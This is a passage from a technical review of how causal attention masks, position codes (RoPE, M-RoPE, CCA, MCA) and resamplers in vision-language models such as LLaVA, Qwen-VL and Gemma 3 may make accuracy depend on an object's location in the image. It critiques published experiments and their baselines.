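Zhu and colleagues also report no control models that received the same fine-tuning without the added average, so some of the improvement could come from the fine-tuning itself. The right answer in the nine-picture test is always yes, so a model can score higher just by saying yes more often. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 12 points below the 32-billion-parameter version, perhaps because it was less likely to report a match. Fine-tuning could have made it more likely to say yes without improving its perception.

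A higher hit rate also makes the gap look smaller in percentage points. On the z scale, which corrects for this, the difference between Qwen2.5-VL-72B's best and worst cells fell from 0.09 to 0.05, a drop of about half rather than two thirds.

Raising λ, which mixes in more of the average, made both Gemma 3n and LLaVA-v1.6 more accurate. Variation between cells fell for Gemma 3n, but for LLaVA-v1.6 it was greatest at intermediate values of λ. If a lack of context caused the gap, adding context would probably reduce it more steadily.

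The POPE results provide little evidence about location. Qwen3-VL's average accuracy rose from 84.5 to 87.0 per cent, but the published scores imply that on the adversarial questions its hit rate stayed at about 87 per cent while false alarms fell from 21 to 17 per cent, so the gain there came from questions about absent objects. Zhu and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 from scratch with AGCI and obtained 87.0 per cent, against a published baseline of 81.4. But Qi and colleagues measured 87.3 for the ordinary model, so much of that gain may depend on the choice of baseline.

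A variant of AGCI would test the mask more directly. Each token could receive an average of only the image tokens that come after it:

$$g_i^{\text{later}} = \frac{1}{L-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{L} v_j$$

The last token in the first model would receive nothing. A second model would receive an average of only the earlier tokens, which the mask already lets it use, and a third would be fine-tuned without any added average. If missing context caused the gap, the first model should improve most, especially on objects near the top.

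### Changing token order and position ids in trained models

Other experiments do change the mask, the position code or both, but they don't report accuracy by location:

| Change | Effect on the mask | Effect on the position code | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an average vector (AGCI) | None | None | Accuracy by location |
| Shuffling image tokens | Each token can attend to different image tokens | Changes distances within the image and to the question | Average accuracy |
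| Mirroring position ids only | None | Changes distances within the image and to the question | Share of answers that change |
| Mirroring token order only | Each token can attend to different image tokens | None | Share of answers that change |
| Adding text between image and question | None within the image | Moves the whole image further from the question | Average accuracy |
| Moving the image after the question | Question can no longer attend to the image | Moves the whole image closer to the answer | Average accuracy |

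Shuffling image tokens changes the effects of both the causal mask and the position code. When Qi and colleagues shuffled LLaVA-1.5's image tokens, accuracy fell from 78.2 to 77.4 per cent on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and from 61.4 to 58.6 per cent on GQA. On CV-Bench 2D, which includes questions about where objects are, it fell by only 0.3 points.

These benchmarks may hardly require the model to know where anything is. Qi and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5 with the image tokens averaged into progressively fewer tokens. Accuracy on GQA, CV-Bench and POPE fell by no more than 8.5 per cent even when a single token replaced all 576, so these benchmarks are weak tests of token order. But Cui and colleagues report that shuffling sharply reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on a synthetic benchmark of spatial questions that the model couldn't answer from context.

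Qi and colleagues attribute the small effect of shuffling to the length of the image tokens' vectors. In LLaVA-1.5, these lengths range from roughly 10 to 1,000, compared with 0.3 to 1 for text tokens. The researchers argue that the model learns to scale down its attention to these large vectors, which also weakens the influence of position.

The explanation needs some adjustment, because LLaVA-1.5's language model rescales every token's vector before calculating attention, so a long vector doesn't raise the scores directly. But each layer adds its results to the unscaled vector, and the same addition changes a long vector relatively little. If image tokens change little from layer to layer, it may not matter much which other image tokens they can attend to. That would be a reason to doubt that the mask has a large effect in LLaVA-1.5, but it is a conjecture until someone measures how much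 the image tokens change.

Shuffling could still help explain why accuracy varies with location. Researchers could shuffle the image tokens many times and measure accuracy at each place in the image. Because no place would keep a fixed position in the sequence, an accuracy gap caused by the mask or position code should largely disappear, while one caused by the encoder or preprocessing should remain. LLaVA-1.5 would suit this test because shuffling alone reduces its accuracy so little.

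Cui and colleagues changed the mask and the position code separately. In one test, they kept the image tokens in place but swapped each token's position id with that of the token in the mirrored position. This changed the position code but not which tokens each token could attend to. In the other test, they moved the tokens to mirrored places in the sequence but kept their ids, so only the effect of the mask changed.

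Neither change had much effect on left–right answers. Mirroring the ids changed at most 2.8 per cent of the answers that had matched the image, and mirroring the order changed between 0.3 and 2.9 per cent of left–right answers, depending on the model. The large effects came from mirroring the position code in the vision encoder.

The id test is weak for Qwen2.5-VL because the model records columns in the slowest-turning coordinates. In an image 36 tokens wide, mirroring the column numbers changes no angle by more than 0.0062 radians. InternVL3-2B is a better test because its one-dimensional ids use all the coordinates. Its angles changed by 0.32 radians on average, but its left–right answers barely changed.

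Even so, the language model can use position ids when it has little other information about position. After Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's information about columns, mirroring the ids changed 20.5 per cent of the InternVL3-2B answers that still matched the image, but there were only 44 of these.

Token order had a larger effect on answers about up and down. These are the shares of such answers that changed in Qwen2.5-VL, in per cent:

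| Change in the language model | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring the row ids only | 5.2 | 11.6 |
| Mirroring the row order only | 16.9 | 18.7 |
| Reading column by column, with ids unchanged | 7.9 | 15.4 |

Mirroring the row order had more effect than mirroring the position ids, which suggests that the mask matters more than the position code for these answers. But part of the effect is probably general disruption, because putting the rows in random order also changed answers. Among the answers that had matched the image, mirroring the row order changed 23.9 per cent in the smaller model and 20.8 per cent in the larger one. Random order changed about half as many, 12.5 and 11.2 per cent.

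None of these results measures the location gap, because a model can use token order to tell up from down and still be equally accurate everywhere in the image.

Researchers could test the cause of the gap by applying the same two changes in the nine-picture test. Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT would be a good candidate because it has a large gap between top and bottom. The mask would be the likely cause if mirroring only the order of the rows moved the model's advantage to the bottom, and the position code would be if mirroring only the ids did so. Random row orders would show how much accuracy the model loses from disruption alone.

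### Moving the whole image

Experiments can also test for decay by changing the distance between the image and the question. They show whether distance matters at all, but they don't measure differences between locations because they move every part of the image by the same amount.

Chen and colleagues trained small models and inserted up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated text between the image and the question. The more text they added, the less the models attended to the image and the less accurate they were. One model averaged 51.5 per cent on 19 benchmarks without the extra text and 46.5 per cent with 8,000 tokens of it.

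They then trained a version with a different position code, called DIPE. When a text token attends to the image, DIPE gives it the position id of the first token in its passage of text, as if the question directly followed the image, however much text lies between them. With 8,000 extra tokens, this version averaged 48.5 per cent, recovering 2 of the 5 points lost. Distance in the position code therefore seems to explain about two fifths of the loss. The rest could come from the extra text taking up some of the model's attention.

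This is the best evidence that distance in the position code can reduce accuracy. But 8,000 tokens is about 14 times as many as LLaVA-1.5 uses for a whole image, and when the question directly followed the image, DIPE made almost no difference (51.4 against 51.5 per cent). So decay may reduce accuracy in long conversations but have little effect within one image. DIPE also leaves the image tokens' position ids unchanged, so the top row is still further from the question than the bottom row, and DIPE wouldn't be expected to remove a location gap even if decay caused it.

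Placing the image last brings it much closer to the answer, so decay predicts higher accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *Where the Image Sits*, found the opposite. He tested seven models on multiple-choice questions from six datasets and took the option letter with the highest probability as the answer:

| Place of the image | Text tokens between image and answer | Accuracy, all seven models (%) | Four Qwen models (%) | Three other models (%) |
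|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before all the text | 45–51 | 70.8 | 74.5 | 65.8 |
| Between instruction and question | 43–46 | 70.9 | 74.7 | 65.7 |
| Between question and options | 31–33 | 67.4 | 73.4 | 59.4 |
| After all the text | 4–6 | 52.2 | 64.8 | 35.3 |

The causal mask is one possible explanation. The question and option tokens can attend to the image only if it comes before them, which lets the model compare each option with the image before answering. If the image comes last, only the few tokens after it can attend to it. The largest drop occurs when the image moves from before the options to after them, which fits this explanation.

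Training is another possible explanation, since most developers train their models with the image first. Gan, Song and colleagues, in *Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Models*, tried to correct this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on examples that mix images and text in other orders. For the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy with the image last changed by between −4.4 and +2.9 points, depending on the benchmark. The extra training therefore didn't solve the problem, although it was small compared with the original training.

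Gan and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower when the image came last. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on MMStar, a test of visual reasoning, fell from 62.4 to 45.8 per cent. But when they moved the image through the text in steps, accuracy was lowest in the middle and partly recovered at the end. They attribute the recovery to the image being closer to the answer, which would be consistent with some decay.

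Zhang found no such recovery on average. The two studies placed the image differently, which may explain the disagreement. In his main comparison, Zhang put the image between complete parts of the prompt, while Gan and colleagues inserted it after a fixed share of the text tokens, which can split a sentence in two. Split sentences may cause some of the low accuracy they found with the image in the middle. Their table for images in the middle doesn't help to check this, because its accuracies before any correction are identical to those for images at the end.

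It is also unclear how well Zhang separated distance from the order of image and text. He writes that the study didn't vary distance independently, but he also reports a comparison in which the image moved across the list of options while its distance from the answer stayed the same, and 14 to 72 per cent of the answers changed. If those figures are right, the order of image and text matters even at a fixed distance.

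## Do two-way image attention, two-dimensional position codes or resamplers remove the gap?

No published test shows that any of these designs removes the location gap. Two-way image attention helps the first few image tokens but barely changed most average scores, and Gemma 3, which uses it, is still about 6 points less accurate on the right of the image than on the left. Two-dimensional position codes shorten the distance between the top of the image and the question, and resamplers eliminate raster order, but there appear to be no comparisons that isolate either design's effect on accuracy by location.

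### What two-way image attention changes

Two-way image attention alters only the mask. If I is the set of places in the sequence that hold image tokens, the mask becomes

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \ \text{ or } \ i, j \in I \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so every image token can attend to the whole image, while text stays causal. In LLaVA-1.5, this opens 165,600 pairs of image tokens that the causal mask blocks. The top-left token can attend to 576 image tokens instead of one.

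Two-way image attention should remove a gap in either direction if the attention mask causes it, because the mask would no longer treat early and late image tokens differently. The distances between image tokens and the question stay the same, so a gap caused by the position code should remain.

*PaliGemma* (2024) describes a broader mask that lets image and prompt tokens all attend to each other, so the image tokens can adapt to the question. Comparing such a model with a causal one would mix the effect of more context within the image with the effect of giving image tokens access to the prompt.

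### Context starvation

In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) ran the best-controlled test of the mask so far. For each of three vision encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP), they trained one model with a causal mask and one with two-way image attention. All six models used the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, the same data and the same language model, Vicuna-7B. Each model kept its mask throughout training, so the language model could learn to use it.

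They mainly measured how well the image tokens record what is in each part of the picture. At every layer of the language model, they trained a linear probe to assign each token to one of 150 classes, such as wall, floor or sky, in ADE20K photographs. They scored the resulting maps by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this divides the area where the prediction and the truth agree by the area that either covers, then averages the results over all classes.

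The probes did worse after the projector than before it, but they recovered in the layers of the language model. To find out why, Wu and colleagues took images in which the model had confused two classes, such as ceiling and sky, and blocked attention to some tokens. When image tokens could not attend to those wrongly labelled as sky, the model corrected its errors in earlier layers. When they could not attend to those correctly labelled as ceiling, more errors remained. Image tokens therefore help correct each other inside the language model, so a token that can attend to few others should benefit less.

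In the CLIP models, the first tokens did benefit less under the causal mask. These are the shares of pixels that the probe labelled correctly, in per cent:

| Image token | Causal mask | Two-way image attention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (top-left corner) | 61.95 | 76.30 | 14.35 |
| Second | 68.51 | 79.33 | 10.82 |
| Third | 70.69 | 79.31 | 8.62 |

Wu and colleagues call this disadvantage context starvation. Both models processed the same photographs, so what usually appears in the corner can't explain the gain. The gain shrinks for tokens later in the sequence, and they conclude that a token needs only a modest number of earlier image tokens to do about as well as it would with two-way attention.

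An effect this local can't explain most location gaps. If the gain kept shrinking at the same rate, about 22 per cent per token, it would average 0.9 points over the 64 tokens in the top left ninth of the image and 0.1 points over the whole image. The top right corner, 23 tokens after the first, would gain almost nothing, yet LLaVA-NeXT 13B was weak in both top corners of the grid of simple objects.

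The probe may also exaggerate how much information the first tokens lack, because each layer has a single probe for all 576 positions. If the causal mask gives the first token an unusual vector, the probe could misclassify it even though the vector still identifies the class. Training a separate probe for the first few positions would show whether this happens.

The mIoU scores give a broader view of the effect:

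| Encoder | After projector, causal | After projector, two-way | Best layer, causal | Best layer, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 33.22 | 32.68 | 40.74 | 41.16 |
| DINOv2 | 42.90 | 40.47 | 44.50 | 44.82 |
| SigLIP | 31.44 | 32.39 | 35.39 | 41.26 |

For CLIP and DINOv2, two-way attention raised the best score by only 0.4 and 0.3 points. Wu and colleagues report one model of each kind, so differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs. The scores differ by more than that after the projector, before the language model's mask has any direct effect.

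SigLIP's 5.9-point gain is far too large to come from a few tokens that lacked context. Its score peaked at layer 12 and then declined under the causal mask, but kept rising until layer 32 with two-way attention. Wu and colleagues report accuracy by token only for the CLIP models, so it is unclear which parts of the image improved with SigLIP. Mapping accuracy by token for the two SigLIP models could show whether the mask affects more of the image than the CLIP results suggest.

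These results also do not fit well with the argument in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) that the causal mask causes a severe imbalance in how image tokens develop inside the language model. With CLIP, the imbalance seems to cause lasting harm only at the very start of the image.

Better internal maps didn't reliably lead to better answers. On POPE, the score rose from 86.8 to 86.9 with CLIP and from 84.4 to 84.8 with SigLIP, but fell from 87.2 to 85.1 with DINOv2. The SigLIP model gained 3.4 points on TextVQA and lost 4.9 on VizWiz, another set of questions about photographs. These scores are averages over the whole image. Running the nine-picture test on the same six models would directly measure the mask's effect on the location gap, because the models in each pair differ only in their mask.

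### Changing the mask without retraining the language model

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, tested two-way attention with a language model that couldn't adapt to it. They trained only a projector of about 50 million parameters and left the vision encoder and the language model, Qwen3-14B, unchanged. Four versions combined the two masks with two places for the image, at the start of the sequence or inside the user's message. These are their accuracies in per cent on MMMU and its harder variant MMMU-Pro, which test subject knowledge with images, and on six visual tasks from BLINK:

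| Mask | Place of the image | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | In the message | 55.3 | 33.2 | 49.7 |
| Two-way | In the message | 53.4 | 33.6 | 48.6 |
| Causal | Start of sequence | 54.0 | 32.5 | 48.3 |
| Two-way | Start of sequence | 51.8 | 32.8 | 48.8 |

Two-way attention lowered the MMMU score by about 2 points with the image in either place and changed the other test scores even less. An MMMU score on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and Lee and colleagues trained each version only once. The versions differed most clearly in when their training loss fell sharply, which was after 647 steps for the causal version with the image in the message and after 765 to 1,230 steps for the others.

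This is weak evidence about models trained with two-way attention from the start. Qwen3-14B was trained on text with no token able to attend to a later one, and its weights stayed frozen when image tokens were allowed to do this. The results are also overall scores, so they don't show whether accuracy became more even across the image.

Some trained models tolerate the change surprisingly well. In *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025) relaxed LLaVA's mask only when the model answered questions, not during training. Letting image tokens attend to each other raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on nine of 13 tasks and lowered it on three. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose on six tasks and fell on three. Most scores are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with 200 questions per task. If so, many of the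 changes amount to only a few answers.

Pei and colleagues' largest gain with two-way image attention was on a text-heavy task they label TextVQA, where the smaller model's score rose from 32.0 to 38.5 per cent. They attribute gains on such tasks to another mask, which lets image tokens attend to later text but not to later image tokens. That mask also gave 38.5 per cent, so the result doesn't show that access to the text caused the gain.

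Access to later image tokens may not have mattered either. Pei and colleagues tried a variant that needs less computation, which condenses the attention scores for later tokens into one number and adds it to the first token's score. According to their formula, the content of later tokens never reaches earlier ones. This variant also scored 38.5 per cent, so the gain could come just from more attention to the first token.

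Many of the tasks also involve several images, and the relaxed mask lets tokens in one image attend to tokens in the next. Any real gain could therefore come from comparing images rather than from fuller context within each image.

*Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment* (2025) reports similar tolerance in a narrower test. It removed the mask between image tokens when scoring which ones to keep, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. *ASAP* (2026) argues that opening the mask equally for all image tokens spreads noise from uninformative backgrounds, so its own mask replaces minus infinity with a penalty that depends on how salient a token is. If backgrounds do spread noise this way, the effect of two-way attention could vary with the background, and location tests should include both plain and cluttered images.

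### FarSight

FarSight also uses the part of the attention matrix that the causal mask blocks, but it isn't two-way attention. *Seeing Far and Clearly* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to reduce hallucination without retraining. Attention weights must add up to one, so a token with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, often on a background patch or a punctuation mark. FarSight adds dummy slots, called registers, to absorb that weight.

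If S holds the attention scores, and C is 1 for permitted pairs and 0 for later tokens, the new weights are

$$\tilde{A} = \operatorname{softmax}(S \odot C + P) \odot C, \qquad P_{ij} = \begin{cases} -(j-i)\,\sigma & \text{if } j > i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The slots for later tokens take part in the softmax, and the second multiplication by C then discards their share. No token receives any content from later ones, so FarSight can't cure context starvation.

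It could even treat the top and bottom of an image differently. Tang and colleagues set σ to 0.8. With that value, if 35 text tokens preceded a LLaVA-1.5 image and all permitted scores were −5, the registers would receive 77 per cent of the top-left token's attention and 17 per cent of the bottom-right token's. If all the scores were zero, the shares would be only about 2 and 0.1 per cent, so the size of any such effect depends on the model's actual scores.

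FarSight improved LLaVA-1.5's hallucination scores. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 48.0 to 41.6 per cent, and the POPE score rose by 3.5 points with random sampling, 3.3 with popular sampling and 3.8 with adversarial sampling. These averages don't show that errors became more evenly spread across the image.

### Gemma 3 as a natural test

Gemma 3 offers a way to check the mask explanation in a finished model. Google's *Gemma explained* and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) both describe it as using two-way attention for image inputs. Two-way attention lets every image token attend to the same image tokens, regardless of its position.

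In the test with nine pictures, Gemma3-12B was still less accurate in the right column than in the left. A causal mask can't explain that gap if the model ran with its normal two-way attention within the image. Its accuracy was almost the same in the top and bottom rows, but two-way attention may not be the reason, because Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which uses a causal mask, also had almost no vertical gap.

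Preprocessing is an unlikely cause too. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes cropping images only when necessary, mainly when they are oblong or very detailed. The test images were 840 × 840 pixels, slightly smaller than the encoder's 896 × 896, so they probably didn't need cropping. Averaging the patches into 256 tokens also treats the left and right sides alike.

The first version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues contains a further clue. They gave all of Gemma 3's image tokens the same position id, without retraining, and measured accuracy again. These are the averages in per cent:

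| Position ids | Left column | Centre column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.4 | 83.5 | 78.2 |
| Identical | 92.7 | 93.0 | 90.5 |

With both identical ids and two-way attention, the language model should have no way to use the order of the image tokens, because rearranging them would change neither which tokens can attend to each other nor any distance in the position code. But the right column was 2.2 points behind the left, and on the z scale the gap fell only from 0.23 to 0.14. Each column average is based on 30,000 answers, so chance is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

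The remaining gap must therefore enter through the token vectors, which the encoder and projector produce. That is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the encoder plays no part. The encoder may represent the right side less accurately, or it may leave a trace of each token's location in its vector, which the language model then uses to favour tokens from the left.

This argument assumes that the researchers ran the model with two-way attention. With an ordinary causal mask, the order of the image tokens would matter, but the answers would still look plausible. Shuffling the image tokens is a simple way to check. If attention is two-way and the tokens have identical position ids, the answers should stay the same, apart from rounding errors.

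The revised version of the paper attributes the gap to the causal mask, but it replaces Gemma3-12B with Gemma 3n. Restoring Gemma3-12B would be useful because it has no causal mask between its image tokens, so it directly tests that explanation.

### M-RoPE and its interleaved form

Two-dimensional position codes leave the mask alone and change the position ids. The best-known example is M-RoPE (multimodal RoPE), the code with separate ids for time, row and column that the Qwen models have used since Qwen2-VL. Suppose that four text tokens with ids 0 to 3 come before an image of two rows and three columns:

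| Code and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional, row 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| One-dimensional, row 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| M-RoPE, row 1 | (4, 4, 4) | (4, 4, 5) | (4, 4, 6) |
| M-RoPE, row 2 | (4, 5, 4) | (4, 5, 5) | (4, 5, 6) |

The question starts at position 10 with the one-dimensional code and at (7, 7, 7) with M-RoPE. M-RoPE places vertically adjacent patches one row apart, instead of three positions apart as in the one-dimensional code.

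The top of the image is now closer to the question, but the distances still aren't equal. The top-left token is (3, 3, 3) away and the bottom-right token is (3, 2, 1) away. Distance could therefore cause differences between left and right as well as between top and bottom.

The effect of an image token's column on attention depends on how the model divides the rotating coordinate pairs among time, row and column. Qwen2.5-VL has 64 pairs in each attention head. The 16 fastest rotate with the time id, the next 24 with the row id and the 24 slowest with the column id. The fastest row pair turns by about 0.03 radians per row, but the fastest column pair turns by only 0.0002 radians per column. Attention to an image token therefore hardly changes with its column distance.

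The interleaved form in Qwen3-VL assigns pairs to time, row and column in turn, so each gets some fast and some slow pairs. With the same rotation speeds as in Qwen2.5-VL, the fastest column pair would turn by about 0.65 radians per column. This makes neighbouring columns much easier to tell apart by their ids, but it also lets column distance influence attention, so finer position information doesn't by itself make accuracy more even.

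In the nine-picture test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a gap of 4.2 points between its best and worst cells. Qwen3-VL-8B varied more and was about 10 points less accurate on average. The two models differ in their encoder, language model, patch size and training data as well as in their position code, so the comparison can't show that interleaving makes accuracy less even. Qwen3-VL-8B's lower average also makes its differences between cells larger in percentage points, because the same difference on the z scale is about 30 per cent larger in those units at 72 per cent accuracy than at 82.5 per cent.

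The gap also varies a lot between models with the same position code, ranging from 1.6 to 4.2 points across three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. InternVL3-8B, which uses one-dimensional position ids, had a gap of 5.2 points, not much larger than that of the smallest Qwen2.5-VL. These figures give little support to Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that M-RoPE probably contributes to Qwen2.5-VL's steadiness.

The closest controlled comparison, by Chen and colleagues, changed how the model computes the distance between text tokens and the image. It left the distances between image tokens unchanged and reported only averages, so it can't show whether two-dimensional ids reduce the location gap. A direct test would train the same model several times with each of one-dimensional ids, M-RoPE and interleaved M-RoPE, and compare accuracy at every location. Adding versions with two-way attention would show whether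 the position codes matter more when the mask treats early and late image tokens the same.

### Resamplers

In a resampler, each token for the language model starts from a learned query vector u, which attends to all the patches. In the simplest case, with a key vector k and a value vector v for each of N patches, the m-th token is

$$z_m = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{u_m^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

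The order of the patches doesn't affect the sum, and the language model receives the results in the order of the queries. Moving a dog from the top of the picture to the bottom therefore doesn't automatically move it later in the sequence. Real resamplers repeat this step over several layers and usually let the queries exchange information, but the order of the patches still has no effect.

Order effects could return in another way, because the causal mask and position ids still apply to the query tokens. If the first few queries learned to cover mainly the top of the image and the last few the bottom, the top would again come early in the sequence. But with BLIP-2's 32 query tokens, the first would be only 31 places further from the question than the last.

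A resampler could also create a location gap. If it reduced 576 patches to 32 tokens, each token would represent 18 patches on average, but the queries need not divide the image evenly. Patch vectors can contain some information about their location, and photographs and captions both tend to favour central subjects, so training might lead the queries to attend mainly to the middle.

Chew and colleagues found that CLIP models are less accurate on off-centre objects. CLIP's class token works much like a single resampler query. If resamplers have the same weakness, they might replace a gap between top and bottom with one between centre and edge.

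There appear to be no published accuracy maps for a model with a resampler. In Tang and colleagues' test on InstructBLIP, which uses a resampler, FarSight reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 55.6 to 51.8 per cent, but these figures are again averages. Neither of the two large grid tests included a resampler model, although the grid of simple objects would be easy to run on InstructBLIP.

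To isolate the effect of raster order, researchers would need to hold the number of tokens constant, since compression can lose detail anywhere in the image. They could train one LLaVA-1.5 model with 36 learned queries and another with 36 tokens made by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 patches. Only the second model's language model would receive the tokens in raster order.

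## Can reordering or renumbering the image tokens even out accuracy?

Several models scored higher on average after researchers renumbered their image tokens, but there is little evidence that their accuracy became more even across the image. BaPA, a method that gives every image token the same position id, has accuracy figures for each location, but they come from a test in which the right answer is always yes. Two other methods, CCA and MCA, number the tokens from the outside of the image towards the middle. They treat the top and bottom alike, but they could make a model favour the centre instead.

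### Moving tokens and renumbering them

Token order affects the language model only through the causal mask and the position ids, and researchers can change either one without the other.

Suppose an image has 36 tokens in a 6 × 6 grid. If the top-left and bottom-right tokens swap places in the sequence but keep their position ids, the top-left token can attend to all 36 image tokens instead of only itself, but its RoPE distance from the question is still 36. If they swap ids but keep their places, the top-left token's distance falls from 36 to 1, but it still can't attend to any other image token. Reversing the token order in training, as Xing and colleagues did in their pilot experiment, changes both which tokens each image token can attend to and its distance from the question.

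A method can also set the position ids and the attention mask directly, so the order in which the image tokens are stored no longer matters.

### Numbering the tokens in rings

Xing and colleagues designed Concentric Causal Attention (CCA) to bring every image token closer to the question. It divides the grid into square rings and gives all the tokens in a ring the same id, counting from the border inwards. In a grid of n × n tokens, the token in row r and column c gets the id

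$$p(r,c) = \min(r,\; c,\; n+1-r,\; n+1-c)$$

For a 6 × 6 grid, the ids are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1&1&1\\ 1&2&2&2&2&1\\ 1&2&3&3&2&1\\ 1&2&3&3&2&1\\ 1&2&2&2&2&1\\ 1&1&1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The border ring has 20 tokens, the next ring 12 and the centre 4. The question's tokens continue from the next position number, 4. CCA also replaces the causal mask between image tokens with one that follows the rings. Each token can attend to its own ring and every ring outside it, so the border tokens attend only to each other and the central tokens attend to the whole image.

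| Token | Image tokens it can attend to, raster order | Image tokens it can attend to, CCA | Distance to question, raster order | Distance to question, CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 20 | 36 | 3 |
| Row 3, column 3 | 15 | 36 | 22 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 36 | 20 | 1 | 3 |

The top-left token gains a lot of context, but the bottom-right token loses some. LLaVA-1.5's 24 × 24 token grid has 12 rings, so the greatest distance from an image token to the first question token falls from 576 to 12.

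CCA treats all four corners alike and all four edges alike, so it should remove any gap between top and bottom, or between left and right, that comes from token order. But the centre is still closest to the question and has the most context. For a perfectly matching query and key, the score would be 97 per cent of its maximum in the centre and 66 per cent at the border, compared with about 23 per cent for the top-left corner in raster order. Long-term decay could still give the centre an advantage over the border, though a smaller one than it would give the bottom over the top in raster order. Zhao and colleagues say that CCA directs more attention to the centre of the image.

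### Did CCA reduce hallucination?

Xing and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with CCA in both of its usual training stages. The resulting model averaged 86.9 per cent accuracy on POPE with COCO images, compared with 81.4 for the ordinary model. The published scores imply that hits rose from 73 to 78 per cent. False alarms fell from 6 to 2 per cent with random sampling, from 9 to 4 with popular sampling and from 15 to 6 with adversarial sampling. On these figures, CCA helped the model find more of the objects present and invent fewer, which one would expect if it made neglected parts of the image easier to use.

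However, 81.4 is the same borrowed baseline that Zhu and colleagues later used for AGCI, and other researchers have measured much higher scores for the ordinary model. *AnchorPrune* (Oh and Kim, 2026), a study of how to discard unneeded image tokens, lists a POPE score of 85.8 for LLaVA-1.5. Qi and colleagues and Wu and colleagues reported even higher scores. These scores may not all use the same questions or measure, but they are so close to CCA's that most of its gain could come from a low baseline.

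CCA's effect on captions also depended on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step, the share of long captions with an invented object fell from 46.2 to 43.0 per cent. With beam search, which compares several candidate texts, it fell only from 49.4 to 48.6 per cent. The captions mentioned about as many of the real objects as before, so the decreases didn't come from leaving objects out. But the test used 500 images, so the 0.8-point drop with beam search amounts to four captions.

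None of these results shows whether CCA narrowed the location gap. The paper maps accuracy by position only for the raster and reversed pilot models, not for CCA itself. Plotting the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and CCA by position on the two million test samples described in the code repository would show whether CCA evened out accuracy or only moved the most accurate area to the centre.

### Numbering the tokens from the corners

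Manhattan Causal Attention (MCA), which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, starts from the four corners instead of the whole border. Each token gets a coordinate x for the number of rows between it and the nearest horizontal edge, and a coordinate y for the number of columns between it and the nearest vertical edge. Its id is the sum:

$$\mu = x + y$$

The ids for a 6 × 6 grid are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&1&2&2&1&0\\ 1&2&3&3&2&1\\ 2&3&4&4&3&2\\ 2&3&4&4&3&2\\ 1&2&3&3&2&1\\ 0&1&2&2&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

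As in CCA, a new mask follows the ids. RoPE then uses the difference between two tokens' ids as their distance:

$$D_{ij} = \mu_j - \mu_i = (x_j - x_i) + (y_j - y_i)$$

The name refers to Manhattan distance, the number of steps between two points on a street grid. Manhattan distance adds the absolute values |xⱼ − xᵢ| and |yⱼ − yᵢ|, but this formula lets a step in one direction cancel a step in the other. The token in row 1, column 3 and the token in row 3, column 1 are four steps apart on the grid, but both have the id 2, so RoPE puts them at a distance of zero. It also puts all four corners at a distance of zero from each other, because the ids only measure how far each token is from its nearest corner.

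MCA uses 23 different position ids for LLaVA-1.5's image tokens, while CCA uses 12. In MCA's numbering, the corners are furthest from the question and the centre is closest, so MCA could favour the centre too.

On POPE, Zhao and colleagues report that MCA raises accuracy from 79.8 to 86.5 per cent, level with CCA. The baseline is again doubtful. It equals the average, across three datasets, of the borrowed LLaVA-1.5 scores in the CCA paper, but the MCA paper labels it as greedy decoding. The same table lists an accuracy of 86.0 for LLaVA-1.5 with beam search, which would reduce the gain to half a point. POPE answers are usually a single word, so greedy decoding and beam search should nearly always agree. The six-point difference between them probably comes from different test conditions.

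The caption results are more encouraging. With MCA, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 47.0 to 38.0 per cent, and the model still mentioned 76.6 per cent of the real objects. The share also fell in LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 44.0 to 37.2 per cent, but barely changed in InternVL-7B (45.8 to 44.9). These figures are all averages over whole images, and Zhao and colleagues map attention across the image but not accuracy.

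### Could favouring the centre raise the average?

Zhao and colleagues also compared different ways of numbering the tokens:

| Numbering | Part of the image closest to the question | POPE accuracy (%) | Captions with an invented object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raster order | Bottom right | 79.8 | 47.0 |
| Reversed raster order | Top left | 76.6 | 48.1 |
| CCA | Centre | 86.5 | 43.0 |
| MCA | Centre | 86.5 | 38.0 |
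| Reversed MCA | Corners | 81.2 | 50.8 |

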